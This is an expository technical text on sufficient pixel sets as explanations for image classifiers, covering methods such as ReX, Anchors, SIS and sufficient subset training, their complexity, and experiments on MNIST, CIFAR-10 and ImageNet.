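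The same thing happened with a handwritten nine in Carter and colleagues' experiments. As the program masked pixels, the probability of "nine" fell below 0.7 and later rose above it again. Stopping at the first fall would have returned a much larger set than the one they found, which gave a probability of 0.704.

Their MNIST network has two convolutional layers of 3×3 filters (32 and 64 filters), max-pooling and two fully connected layers. It labels 99.1% of test images correctly. The method only has to run the network, so ReLUs don't complicate it as they do a verifier. However, it establishes very little. Masking any one pixel of a set it finds would lower the confidence below τ, but a smaller set might exist, and the result holds for only one background.

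### Causal explanations

In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern define an explanation relative to a chosen set of background images. Writing the explanation's pixels into every image in the set must produce the label each time, and no smaller part of the explanation may do the same. The pixels must also be part of a cause of the label, which follows from the other conditions if the pixels vary independently and some image gets a different label.

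They also allow explanations that work for only a certain share of the images. In one example, the explanation is a cat's head, and its score depends on how many images the network would label "cat" if the head were pasted onto them. A small head might work only on the original photograph, while a large one would work on many more images.

A program called ReX searches for explanations of this type in photographs. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* with a picture of a bus partly hidden by a person. ReX divides the picture at random into four rectangles and masks them in every combination, which takes 14 tests besides the original image. A rectangle that gets the label "bus" by itself scores 1, and two that get it only together score ½ each. ReX then divides each high-scoring rectangle into four and continues until the pieces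 contain fewer than ten pixels. If two rectangles are needed together, it leaves one visible while dividing the other.

The scores depend on where the first cuts fall, so ReX repeats the process with new random cuts and averages the results. Finally, it starts from a fully masked image and restores pixels from the highest score down until the label returns. It never tries to remove a restored pixel, so the set may contain unnecessary pixels.

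After one round, the map of scores for the bus was crude. After ten, it had a peak on each side of the person, and after 100, the area around the rear tyre scored highest. The rear tyre alone was enough for the label "bus", whereas an explanation based on the front tyre also included a small piece of the rear one.

Explanations averaged 3% to 5% of the image in these experiments. Their size depends heavily on the type of network. An earlier version of the paper, *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), reports results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Explanations there averaged 3.3% of the image for the convolutional network ResNet50 and 16.9% for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

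ReX tests less than Chockler and Halpern's definition can require. The 2025 version defines the set of images as all partial coverings of the original photograph, then treats checking all of them as equivalent to checking only the one with every free pixel masked. This equivalence fails for some classifiers. In the five-pixel image with ink at a, d and e, pixel d passes the check with everything else blank, but uncovering e changes the label to 0. The 2026 version calls its sets "single-context" explanations, which describes the test more accurately.

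### Random backgrounds

Instead of one background, we can consider all of them and accept some exceptions. A set S is sufficient with probability δ when:

```
Pr( f(z) = c  given that  z_i = x_i for all pixels i in S )  ≥  δ
```

The probability depends on how we draw z. If every image is equally likely, it is the share of images labelled c among those that contain the fixed pixels. In the five-pixel table, {d} is sufficient with probability 0.8, and at δ = 0.7 no pixel has to stay fixed.

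Fixing another pixel can lower the probability, just as it can change the label with a fixed background. In the image with ink at a, d and e, fixing d gives a probability of 81%, but fixing e as well lowers it to 62.5%. This is why, as Arenas and colleagues showed, testing pixels one at a time can't prove that a set has no smaller sufficient subset.

Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, accept sets from which no single feature can be dropped. They show the drawback with a three-feature decision tree and a probability threshold of δ = 0.7. If the program tries to drop feature 3 first, it ends with features 1 and 2, which give a probability of 0.75, even though feature 3 alone gives exactly 0.7 and so meets the threshold. Such cases may be rare, since in earlier experiments with decision trees 99.8% of these sets contained no smaller sufficient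 set.

Each step requires an estimate of the probability. The simplest way is to fill the free pixels at random and count how often the label survives. To be within t of the true probability, with at most a chance q of a larger error, Izza and colleagues need N samples, where:

```
N ≥ ln(2/q) / (2t²)
```

At 95% confidence, limiting the error to 0.05 requires 738 samples, and limiting it to 0.01 requires about 18,400. The digit experiments used δ = 0.99 and a slower approximate counter, because that counter's error is a proportion of the true count.

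The experiments used binarized networks that distinguish two MNIST digits in black-and-white images. For each image, the program found an ordinary sufficient reason, then dropped pixels from it as long as the estimated probability stayed at 99% or more.

| Digits | Pixels for every image | Pixels for 99% of images | Seconds for the second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 8 | 28.8 | 10.1 | 345 |
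| 1 and 6 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 126 |
| 2 and 6 | 18.6 | 12.0 | 28 |
| 4 and 9 | 26.1 | 9.8 | 88 |

For zeros and eights, the search ran out of time on 11 of the 100 images. For the others, allowing a 1% exception rate made the set nearly 19 pixels smaller on average. When pixels are black and white, a set with 19 fewer pixels covers about half a million times as many images.

But the exceptions could include every realistic image. With ten pixels fixed in a black-and-white image of MNIST's size, 1% of the possible images is about 10^231. By the earlier rough estimate, only about 10^34 images resemble MNIST digits. The test therefore measures how the network labels static, and a ten-pixel set for "zero" could pass at 99% even if the network labelled every legible eight containing those pixels "eight".

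Finding the smallest set remains hard under all these definitions. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, prove the following for ReLU networks, extending earlier results by Barceló, Wäldchen and others to grey-scale inputs:

| What replaces the free pixels | Finding a smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|
| One fixed background | NP-complete |
| Random values | NP^PP-hard |
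| Every value within a given range | Σ2p-complete |

With a fixed background, checking a set is easy, and the difficulty comes only from the number of possible sets. With random values, checking a set also involves counting. PP is the class of problems that involve deciding whether more than half of all settings meet a condition, and NP^PP contains those that combine a search for a set with such decisions. For both fixed and random backgrounds, it is NP-hard even to guarantee a set within a factor of n^0.99 of the smallest, where n is the number of pixels, although for large images this guarantee is hardly better than returning the whole image.

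### Anchors, and what happens on other backgrounds

Anchors, which Marco Ribeiro and others introduced in 2018, is the best-known method that uses random replacement. It divides an image into segments and looks for those that, when kept fixed, make the label highly likely while the rest vary. Working with segments keeps the search short, but the result can't be finer than the segments.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten two that they divided into three parts. An anchor would naturally include the two parts that make up the digit and leave out the background. Their own program also kept some background pixels. They explain that the network may need those on the left and in the middle to be dark to rule out a zero or a three. An anchor containing only the digit doesn't guarantee the label if these pixels change.

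Bassan and colleagues measured how often pixel sets from three methods keep a fully connected MNIST network's label when the other pixels are replaced in different ways. The methods were Anchors, sufficient input subsets (SIS) and a gradient-based search adapted from work by Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi. The last three columns give the share of test images that kept their label.

| Method | Pixels fixed | Attack with changes up to 0.12 | Uniformly random values | All black |
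|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0% | 97.5% | 91.1% | 16.1% |
| SIS | 2.4% | 98.1% | 90.7% | 46.1% |
| Gradient search | 40.4% | 97.6% | 94.1% | 16.7% |

About five in six anchors failed to preserve the label against a black background, the natural one for an MNIST digit. Fixing more pixels didn't necessarily help, since the gradient search kept more than 300 of the 784 pixels and did barely better than Anchors. A set that preserves the label when the other pixels are random may depend on their average brightness, which a black background removes.

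The high figures for small changes also call for caution because they come from an attack, which uses the gradient of the network's error to search for a change that alters the label. The attack can fail even when such a change exists.

### Guarantees for realistic images only

Most of the combined images in these tests look nothing like the data. A cat's head pasted onto a photograph of a kitchen looks strange even though both photographs are real, and a few pixels of a digit surrounded by grey averages don't look like handwriting. Bassan and colleagues warn that a network's response to such mixtures may be misleading about which pixels are sufficient.

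We can avoid the problem by restricting the combined image instead of the background. If C is the set of allowed images, S is sufficient under the constraint when:

```
for every image z in C:  if z_i = x_i for all pixels i in S,  then f(z) = c
```

Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, develop this idea for binary features. In their simplest example, a classifier outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal. If both are 1, the only sufficient reason includes both. But suppose the second input is always 1 when the first is, as when the first indicates pregnancy and the second indicates that the patient is a woman. Then the first input is a sufficient reason by itself.

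The same can happen with pixels. Suppose no allowed five-pixel image has ink at both d and e, perhaps because no pen stroke covers both. Then e is blank in every allowed image with ink at d, so {d} replaces {d, e} as a sufficient reason. Gorji and Rubin prove that every ordinary sufficient reason for an allowed image contains at least one that is sufficient under the constraint.

For MNIST, we might allow only images whose two outermost rows and columns on every side are black. The 208 pixels in this border could then never appear in a sufficient reason, because fixing them would not rule out any allowed image. This would remove the blank margin as a likely cause of the long reasons that Ignatiev and colleagues found.

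Gorji and Rubin compute these reasons by giving every forbidden image the label of the image being explained. If κ is a formula for the constraint and φ is one for the label, they look for ordinary sufficient reasons for κ → φ, which is true whenever κ is false or φ is true. Existing programs can therefore compute them. Giving forbidden images the opposite label can make reasons longer, because a reason then has to rule out every forbidden image.

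A constrained reason may be short because of the constraint rather than the network. Suppose the only allowed images are the 60,000 MNIST training images, converted to black and white. Sixteen pixels have 65,536 possible combinations of values, enough in principle to give every image its own. A set of pixels could then be sufficient just because no other allowed image has the same values at those pixels, and the guarantee would cover only the original image.

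### Why realism makes checking harder

A blank border is easy to express as a formula, but there is no known short formula for "looks like a handwritten digit". The obvious substitute is a second network trained to recognise realistic images. A verifier would then have to search for an image that contains the fixed pixels, that the second network accepts as realistic, and that the classifier labels differently from the original image.

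Restricting the check for sufficiency to realistic images can make an easy problem hard. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when pixel p is ink, which needs only one neuron. Without the restriction, checking a set is trivial. Now suppose an image counts as realistic if it has ink at p or if its other pixels satisfy some logical formula. All realistic images are labelled 1 only if no setting of the other pixels satisfies the formula, and deciding that is a standard coNP-complete problem. The difficulty comes entirely from the definition of "realistic", which a network of ReLUs can compute.

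Constraints don't make the general problem easier either, since allowing every image is one possible constraint. They can still help with particular images by excluding most of the static.

It is safer for the realism test to accept too many images than too few. If it accepts some static, the reason may contain more pixels than necessary, but the guarantee still holds for every realistic image. If it rejects some real images, the network may give those images another label even when they contain all the fixed pixels.

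### Who decides what is realistic

Chockler and Halpern let the person asking for the explanation choose the set of images, and this choice affects what counts as a good explanation. Suppose a classifier for detecting brain tumours labels a scan "no tumour". Tumours are rare in the general population, so for nearly any pixel value, nearly all scans with that value get the same label. A single pixel could then count as a good explanation, although no doctor would accept it.

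They solve this by considering scans from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and by demanding a probability very close to 1. An explanation must then include pixels from all the likely tumour sites. They also suggest a grid of dark grey patches, spaced too closely for the smallest detectable tumour to fit between them. The grid works because tumours show up light on the scans, but it would not work for explaining why a photograph contains no cat.

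Medical knowledge determines the set of images here, but other users may need a different set. The developer of a digit reader might care only about clean scans, while a bank using it to read cheques must also expect smudges and forgeries. Attackers can choose their images, so a guarantee based on typical data gives little protection against them. For example, the sticker that made a network label a table "toaster" was printed and photographed in the ordinary way, but the training data probably contained nothing like it.

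Chockler and colleagues argue that a partly covered photograph is a valid image, since real objects often block the view. This supports testing with masks, but hiding part of a bus behind a uniform patch of colour is a different test from hiding it behind a parked car.

### Networks that output their own sufficient pixels

Another way to deal with strange mixed images is to train the network on them, as Bassan and colleagues do in sufficient subset training (SST). Their network outputs the usual class scores and a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The pixels whose number is at least 0.5 form the set S.

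During training, each image goes through the network twice. On the second pass, the pixels in S keep their values and new values replace the rest. Training then minimises:

```
prediction loss  +  λ × faithfulness loss  +  ξ × size loss
```

The prediction loss penalises wrong labels on the original image. The faithfulness loss penalises a mixed image whose class probabilities don't support the label from the first pass. The size loss is the sum of the pixel scores, and without it the network could keep every pixel.

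Bassan and colleagues tried three ways of replacing the free pixels in MNIST images. The first sets them all to black, and the second draws their values uniformly at random. The third is an adversarial attack that changes the free pixels by up to 0.12 in whichever direction is most likely to change the label. They tested each network with the kind of replacement it was trained on.

| Replacement | Pixels fixed | Test images that kept their label | Change in accuracy |
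|---|---|---|---|
| All black | 23.69% (about 186) | 96.52% | −1.26% |
| Uniformly random | 0.65% (about 5) | 99.11% | +0.36% |
| Attack up to 0.12 | 1.42% (about 11) | 99.28% | +0.15% |

SST's sets are small and, by its own criteria, reliable. It produces each one in about a millionth of a second, compared with 4.34 seconds for SIS. But the sets come from networks trained to have small sets, so they don't show how many pixels an ordinary network needs. The label also changed for some test images, so SST doesn't prove that a given set is sufficient.

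The sufficiency of the smallest sets may depend little on the pixels they contain. An attack on nearly all the pixels closely resembles adversarial training, a standard way to make networks resist small changes. If the network learns to keep its label under such changes anyway, fixing no pixels would preserve the label almost as well as fixing the 11.

The same network chooses the five pixels and classifies the mixed image, so training could produce a code, such as keeping one particular black pixel whenever the image is a seven. The loss does not prevent this. The pixels would then be sufficient for the label without showing why the network classified the original image as a seven.

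Raising the weight ξ gives smaller sets that fail more often. As ξ approaches zero, the sets level off at about half the pixels, probably because about half the pixel scores start above 0.5 and training hardly changes them.

Results were weaker on photographs. Bassan and colleagues used the attack to train ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and compared the results with those of other methods applied to ordinary networks.

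| Method | CIFAR-10: pixels fixed | CIFAR-10: label kept | ImageNet: pixels fixed | ImageNet: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 20.88% | 86.47% | 20.29% | 88.94% |
| SIS | 0.87% | 84.64% | 0.15% | 77.32% |
| SST | 12.99% | 90.43% | 0.46% | 80.88% |

On ImageNet, the attack changed the label of nearly one in five images despite the fixed pixels. Anchors did better there, but it kept over 40 times as many pixels and took about two minutes per image. SST also reduced accuracy, by 1.96% on CIFAR-10 and 4.7% on ImageNet. Lowering λ and ξ would preserve accuracy but might make the sets larger or less reliable. The second pass doubles the training computation, and the attack adds more because it takes several steps.

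## What sufficient pixels reveal about the features a network uses

Shi and colleagues say their network is "not learning the conceptual differences" between a zero and a one. Their three-pixel result supports one version of this claim. A stronger version, that the network recognises handwritten zeros by those three pixels, needs a premise that the proof doesn't provide. The full argument runs as follows:

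1. Three white pixels guarantee the label "zero", whatever the other pixels show.
2. Some images that contain those three pixels look like a one to people.
3. So the network's rule for "zero" differs from the human concept.
4. The network labels handwritten zeros "zero" because of those three pixels.
5. So it doesn't use the features that people recognise in a zero, such as the ring and the hole inside it.

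Steps 1 to 3 are sound. The compiled circuit proves step 1, and Shi and colleagues drew an image that satisfies step 2. One such image is enough for step 3, because two rules that give different answers for the same image are different. The network's errors on about 1.3% of the test images also suggest that the rules differ, but some of those digits may be hard for people to read too.

It is less telling that the network labels so much static "zero", since it has no third label to give.

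Step 4 doesn't follow from step 1. The proof covers every image that shares three pixel values with the zero, but it doesn't show what produced the zero's own label. Other pixels in the same image might also guarantee that label.

### Many reasons for one label

The shortest reason may not be typical, because the algorithm chose it for its size, and there can be many alternatives. In the earlier example with made-up weights, any three of the six outer neurons outweigh the rest. One white pixel at the centre of any of the four windows that feed an outer neuron is enough to force it on. Suppose a zero has ink at two of the four centres for every outer neuron. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six neurons and 8 ways to choose one inked centre for each, so this zero has at least 160 three-pixel reasons, and no pixel belongs to all of them.

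Even a complete list of sufficient reasons doesn't show which one the network "used". In the five-pixel image with a = b = c = d = 1 and e = 0, the sufficient reasons are {a}, {b, c} and {d, e}. The network below computes the same function as the original, so it has the same sufficient reasons for every image, but its neurons work differently.

```
h1     = step(a − 1)
h2     = step(b + c − 2)
h3     = step(d − e − 1)
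output = step(h1 + h2 + h3 − 1)
```

If we switch off a in this version, h1 switches off too, though the label stays at 1. In the original network, switching off a changes no neuron's output, because b and c keep the first hidden neuron on. The two networks have the same sufficient reasons, since these depend only on which label each image gets.

We could test step 4 more directly by turning the three pixels black in many handwritten zeros. If the label rarely changed, the network would not need those pixels to recognise a zero. Shi and colleagues report no such test.

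Photographs can also have several sufficient sets. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal groups of patches that preserved at least 90% of a network's original confidence. For 80% of the photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough. In their widest search, they found two or more groups with no patches in common for 18% of photographs. When two groups could share one patch, at least 31% of photographs had several groups. They report an average of nearly two non-overlapping groups per photograph, which is too high to be consistent with these percentages.

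### The complete reason

One remedy is to look for pixels that appear in every sufficient reason. Another is to report the complete reason of Darwiche and Hirth, which joins all the sufficient reasons with OR. For three images in the five-pixel network, these are:

| Image | Label | Complete reason | Pixels in every reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = c = d = 1, e = 0 | 1 | a OR (b AND c) OR (d AND NOT e) | none |
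| only b and c are 1 | 1 | b AND c | b, c |
| blank | 0 | NOT a AND NOT d AND (NOT b OR NOT c) | a, d |

Darwiche and Hirth allow the word "because" only when there is a single sufficient reason. The second image has only one, so we can say that it gets the label 1 because of b and c. The first image has more than one, so we can't explain its label that way, but we can say that the label would stay the same even if a and d were blank, because of b and c.

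When an image has too many reasons to list, we can still write the complete reason, which combines them all, as a circuit. To find out whether a pixel is in every reason, we give it the opposite value and check whether the circuit can still output 1. If it can't, the pixel is in every reason. This check takes one pass through the circuit.

Darwiche and Hirth also use sufficient reasons to check whether a decision depends on features it shouldn't, such as an applicant's hometown. They prove that changing only those features can alter the decision exactly when every sufficient reason contains at least one of them. In their college example, all four sufficient reasons for admitting one applicant include his rich hometown, and the college would reject him if his hometown weren't rich.

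We can check in the same way whether a label depends on an image's black background. The three pixels that suffice for the zero's label are all ink, so no change to the background can alter that label. Any image labelled "one" depends on its background, because filling in whichever of those three pixels are black changes its label to "zero".

We learn more from the three pixels about how the network recognises ones than about how it recognises zeros, because it may have many other ways to recognise a zero.

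### Maps of the whole network

Shi and colleagues also used the compiled circuit to map how each pixel affects the network across all possible images. One map shows how likely each pixel is to be white in an image the network labels "one". The other marks pixels that can change the label in only one direction. For example, making a certain pixel white might change some images from "zero" to "one" but none from "one" to "zero".

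Here is the same information for the five-pixel network, which gives the label 1 to 23 images:

| Pixel | Images labelled 1 in which it is white | Effect of making it white |
|---|---|---|
| a | 16 of 23 (70%) | only towards 1 |
| b | 13 of 23 (57%) | only towards 1 |
| c | 13 of 23 (57%) | only towards 1 |
| d | 13 of 23 (57%) | only towards 1 |
| e | 10 of 23 (43%) | only towards 0 |

In the digit network, pixels in the middle, where a handwritten one usually has ink, were somewhat more likely to be white when the label was "one". Shi and colleagues rescaled the map's colours to make the pattern clearer, so it shows the direction of each effect better than its size. The map also gives equal weight to every possible image, including static.

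Most pixels in the second map push in one direction only, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that the network's behaviour is fairly simple. If every pixel did this, we could check whether a set was sufficient by running the network once. We would give each free pixel the value that counts against the label and see whether the label stayed the same.

A single neuron always has this property, so the digit network may do little more than weigh ink in the middle against ink at the sides. The map doesn't prove this, since pixels can push in one direction and still work in combination, as b and c do in the five-pixel network. But it does rule out that the label depends on only three pixels, because every pixel the network doesn't ignore can change the label of some image.

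The map also marks the pixels that the network ignores completely. These form a band along the right and bottom borders and a block closer to the middle. Shi and colleagues found that the pixels in this block feed only the second-layer neuron that never affects the label. Because of how the network's windows overlap, the block must contain 9, 12 or 16 pixels, depending on the neuron's position.

A neuron can be irrelevant even if the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. Suppose the output is step(2x + 2y + 0.5z − 1), where x, y and z are each 0 or 1. Without z, the total is −1, 1 or 3. Adding 0.5 never changes whether the total is below zero, so z has no effect on the output. Deciding whether an input affects a neuron's output is NP-hard in general, but it is easy once the neuron has been compiled into a circuit.

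### Patterns in digits and traffic signs

Sets with weaker guarantees can still be informative when there are many to compare. Carter and colleagues collected sufficient input subsets from the MNIST test images that their convolutional network confidently labelled "four". They grouped the sets by pixel position and found eight clusters, each with a different arrangement of strokes. One consisted of parallel slanted lines, a pattern they say never occurs in other digits.

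For images of the digit four, Carter and colleagues compared the sufficient pixel sets of a convolutional network with those of a fully connected network of similar accuracy. The convolutional network's sets were mostly connected strokes from a small part of the digit, while the fully connected network's were spread across the whole shape. Sets from one network were usually not enough for the other to label the image "four". Carter and colleagues infer that the convolutional network is more likely to mistake other handwritten characters for fours if those characters share some of the same strokes.

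The MNIST clusters have no independent check, but sufficient input subsets can be tested more directly on networks that predict where proteins bind to DNA, because biologists already know many of the binding patterns. Across 422 datasets, the subsets matched the known patterns more closely than sets from the other methods tested.

Proofs can show what the background contributes to a prediction. For an image of a handwritten "1", Wu and colleagues coloured each pixel that VeriX kept according to the label of that pixel's counterexample. Different groups of pixels ruled out "8", "5" and "2". Many of these pixels were in the black background, where the prediction depended on ink being absent.

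For traffic signs, by contrast, the pixels that VeriX kept lay mostly inside the signs, and for "road work" and "no passing" they included the white area around the dark symbols. Wu and colleagues say their convolutional network could safely disregard the surroundings. Convolution might explain the difference from their MNIST network, which was fully connected, but they also let the MNIST pixels change ten times as far, by 5% instead of 0.5%. A larger change to the surroundings might have altered the traffic sign labels.

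### Overinterpretation

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied sufficient input subsets to photographs. They call it overinterpretation when a network assigns a label with high confidence based on pixels that mean nothing to people.

In one study of CIFAR-10, researchers kept the 5% of pixels that mattered most to a network, about 51 per image, and masked the rest. The networks were slightly more confident on these images than on the full ones, and almost as accurate. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the masked images got 19.2% right on average, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see full CIFAR-10 images.

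Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only the chosen 5% of each training image and tested them on the chosen 5% of each test image. For comparison, they trained other networks on random pixels.

| Network | Full images | Original network, chosen 5% | New network, chosen 5% | New network, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
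| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

Results on ImageNet were similar. An Inception v3 network needed only 9% of the pixels on average to be at least 90% confident. New networks trained on a chosen 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77.5% for the original network on full images. In a picture of a pizza, the sufficient pixels were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. For traffic lights and street signs, they were in the sky.

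A set of pixels can be sufficient without showing which pixels the network used on the full image, as with the three reasons in the five-pixel network. In ImageNet photographs, the sufficient pixels were on average concentrated near the borders, and Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But they found these pixels with a faster, gradient-based version of their method, which on CIFAR-10 also favoured the edges and produced different maps from the original search. For one network, even the original search collected pixels along the bottom border because of how it broke ties.

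### A defect or a regularity in the data?

Small, meaningless sets might reflect a defect in the network. In that case, the pixels should be of little use to a new network, and better training on the same photographs should fix the problem. The sets might instead reflect a real regularity in the dataset, such as bamboo appearing in many photographs of pandas. A new network trained only on those pixels should then do well on test images from the same source, and any network could fail on images where the regularity is missing.

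Carter and colleagues favour the second explanation because their new networks did well on the test images, even when the pixels came from a network with a different architecture. But existing networks did poorly on each other's pixels. One ResNet18 correctly labelled 94.8% of its own 5% images, while a second, trained from a different random start, correctly labelled only 25.8% of them. It seems that CIFAR-10 contains many patterns that predict the label and that each network learns only some of them.

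In the retraining experiment, however, the search chose the pixels that best supported the label the original network had predicted from the full image. The positions of those pixels may therefore reveal the label, even if their colours contain little information about the object. A new network could learn to read the label from these positions, and its accuracy would then closely match the original's, as it does in the table. The random pixels don't have this problem, and they gave about 50% accuracy, five times the rate for guessing. Sparse pixels therefore do carry information about the object, though perhaps much less than the chosen ones suggest.

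The training method, like the data, seems to affect the sufficient sets. When Carter and colleagues randomly masked 20% of the pixels during both training and testing, the sets grew larger. Accuracy rose by five to six percentage points on corrupted images but fell by one to three points on clean ones. Averaging the predictions of several networks also gave larger sets and higher accuracy. But a network trained to resist adversarial changes still had small, meaningless sets.

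The same question applies to the three-pixel zero. Ink at all three pixels may be a reliable sign in USPS that a digit isn't a one. The network mislabels every image of a one with ink at all three, so such images can make up no more than about 1.3% of the test set. If this regularity explains why three pixels are enough, they should stop being sufficient once the training data includes added ones with stray ink there. If they were still sufficient, the network's small size or its training would be a more likely cause.

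### Comparing architectures

If networks learn different patterns, their sufficient sets should differ too. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) compared 15 networks, three from each of five architectures, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They found the sets with ReX, masking the other pixels with a constant value.

| Architecture | Average set size for each network | Accuracy on 500 labelled images |
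|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.0–8.1% of the image | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 9.9–15.6% | 87.2–90.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 13.4–14.4% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 80.0–84.0% |

Convolution alone doesn't explain these differences, because ConvNeXt and Inception are both convolutional. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the very small sets in the large ConvNeXt and EVA networks may be a sign of overfitting, but these networks were also among the most accurate. Kelly and colleagues also consider that small sets could instead mean that a network handles masked images well. EVA and ConvNeXt V2 both learn from partly masked images before they learn to classify.

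The sets also differed in location. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no shared pixels. The averages between the best networks of each architecture ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. They are low partly because the sets differ in size. If one set covers 5% of an image and the other 22%, the coefficient can't exceed about 0.37, even when the larger set contains the smaller one.

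Two networks can rely on similar pixels and still assign different labels. For a photograph of a home theatre, a ConvNeXt network and an EVA network had sufficient pixel sets of similar size and position, but one labelled the image "television" and the other "home theater". For a photograph of a grey fox, the best networks all chose the label "hyena", and none of their sets included the fox's black-striped tail, which people would use to identify it.

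It is unclear whether set size can help detect mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that sets for wrong labels were larger than sets for correct ones, by an average of 2.6% of the image's area. Carter and colleagues had found that they were smaller on CIFAR-10. The two studies used different datasets and networks. Their methods also differ, since ReX's sets only have to preserve the label, while sufficient input subsets must also reach a chosen level of confidence.

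### Do sufficient sets help people?

Very small sets may be hard for people to interpret. In one example from Chockler and colleagues, 0.03% of a photograph was enough for the label "ladybug". Kelly and colleagues avoid calling their own sets explanations, partly because it isn't obvious that such small sets would explain anything to a person.

Shitole and colleagues tested whether seeing several sufficient sets helps people predict a network's behaviour. They showed 100 participants two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and asked which copy the network would classify more confidently as the original label. Some participants saw a heat map, while others saw a structured attention graph, which displays several sufficient groups of patches and how the network's confidence falls when one or two patches are removed.

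*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that the graphs raised average accuracy from 57% to 86%. Heat maps made no significant difference, and average scores with them were slightly lower than with no explanation. One possible reason is that a heat map draws attention to a single region when any of several would be enough for the label.

The sufficient groups alone don't account for all of the improvement. In a separate comparison, people understood the importance of different patches better with the full graph than with only the groups at its top. The graph also shows what happens when parts of the image are missing, which is close to what participants had to answer in the test, so they may have read some answers off the graph without understanding the network more broadly. The test didn't measure whether they could predict the network's labels for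 new photographs.
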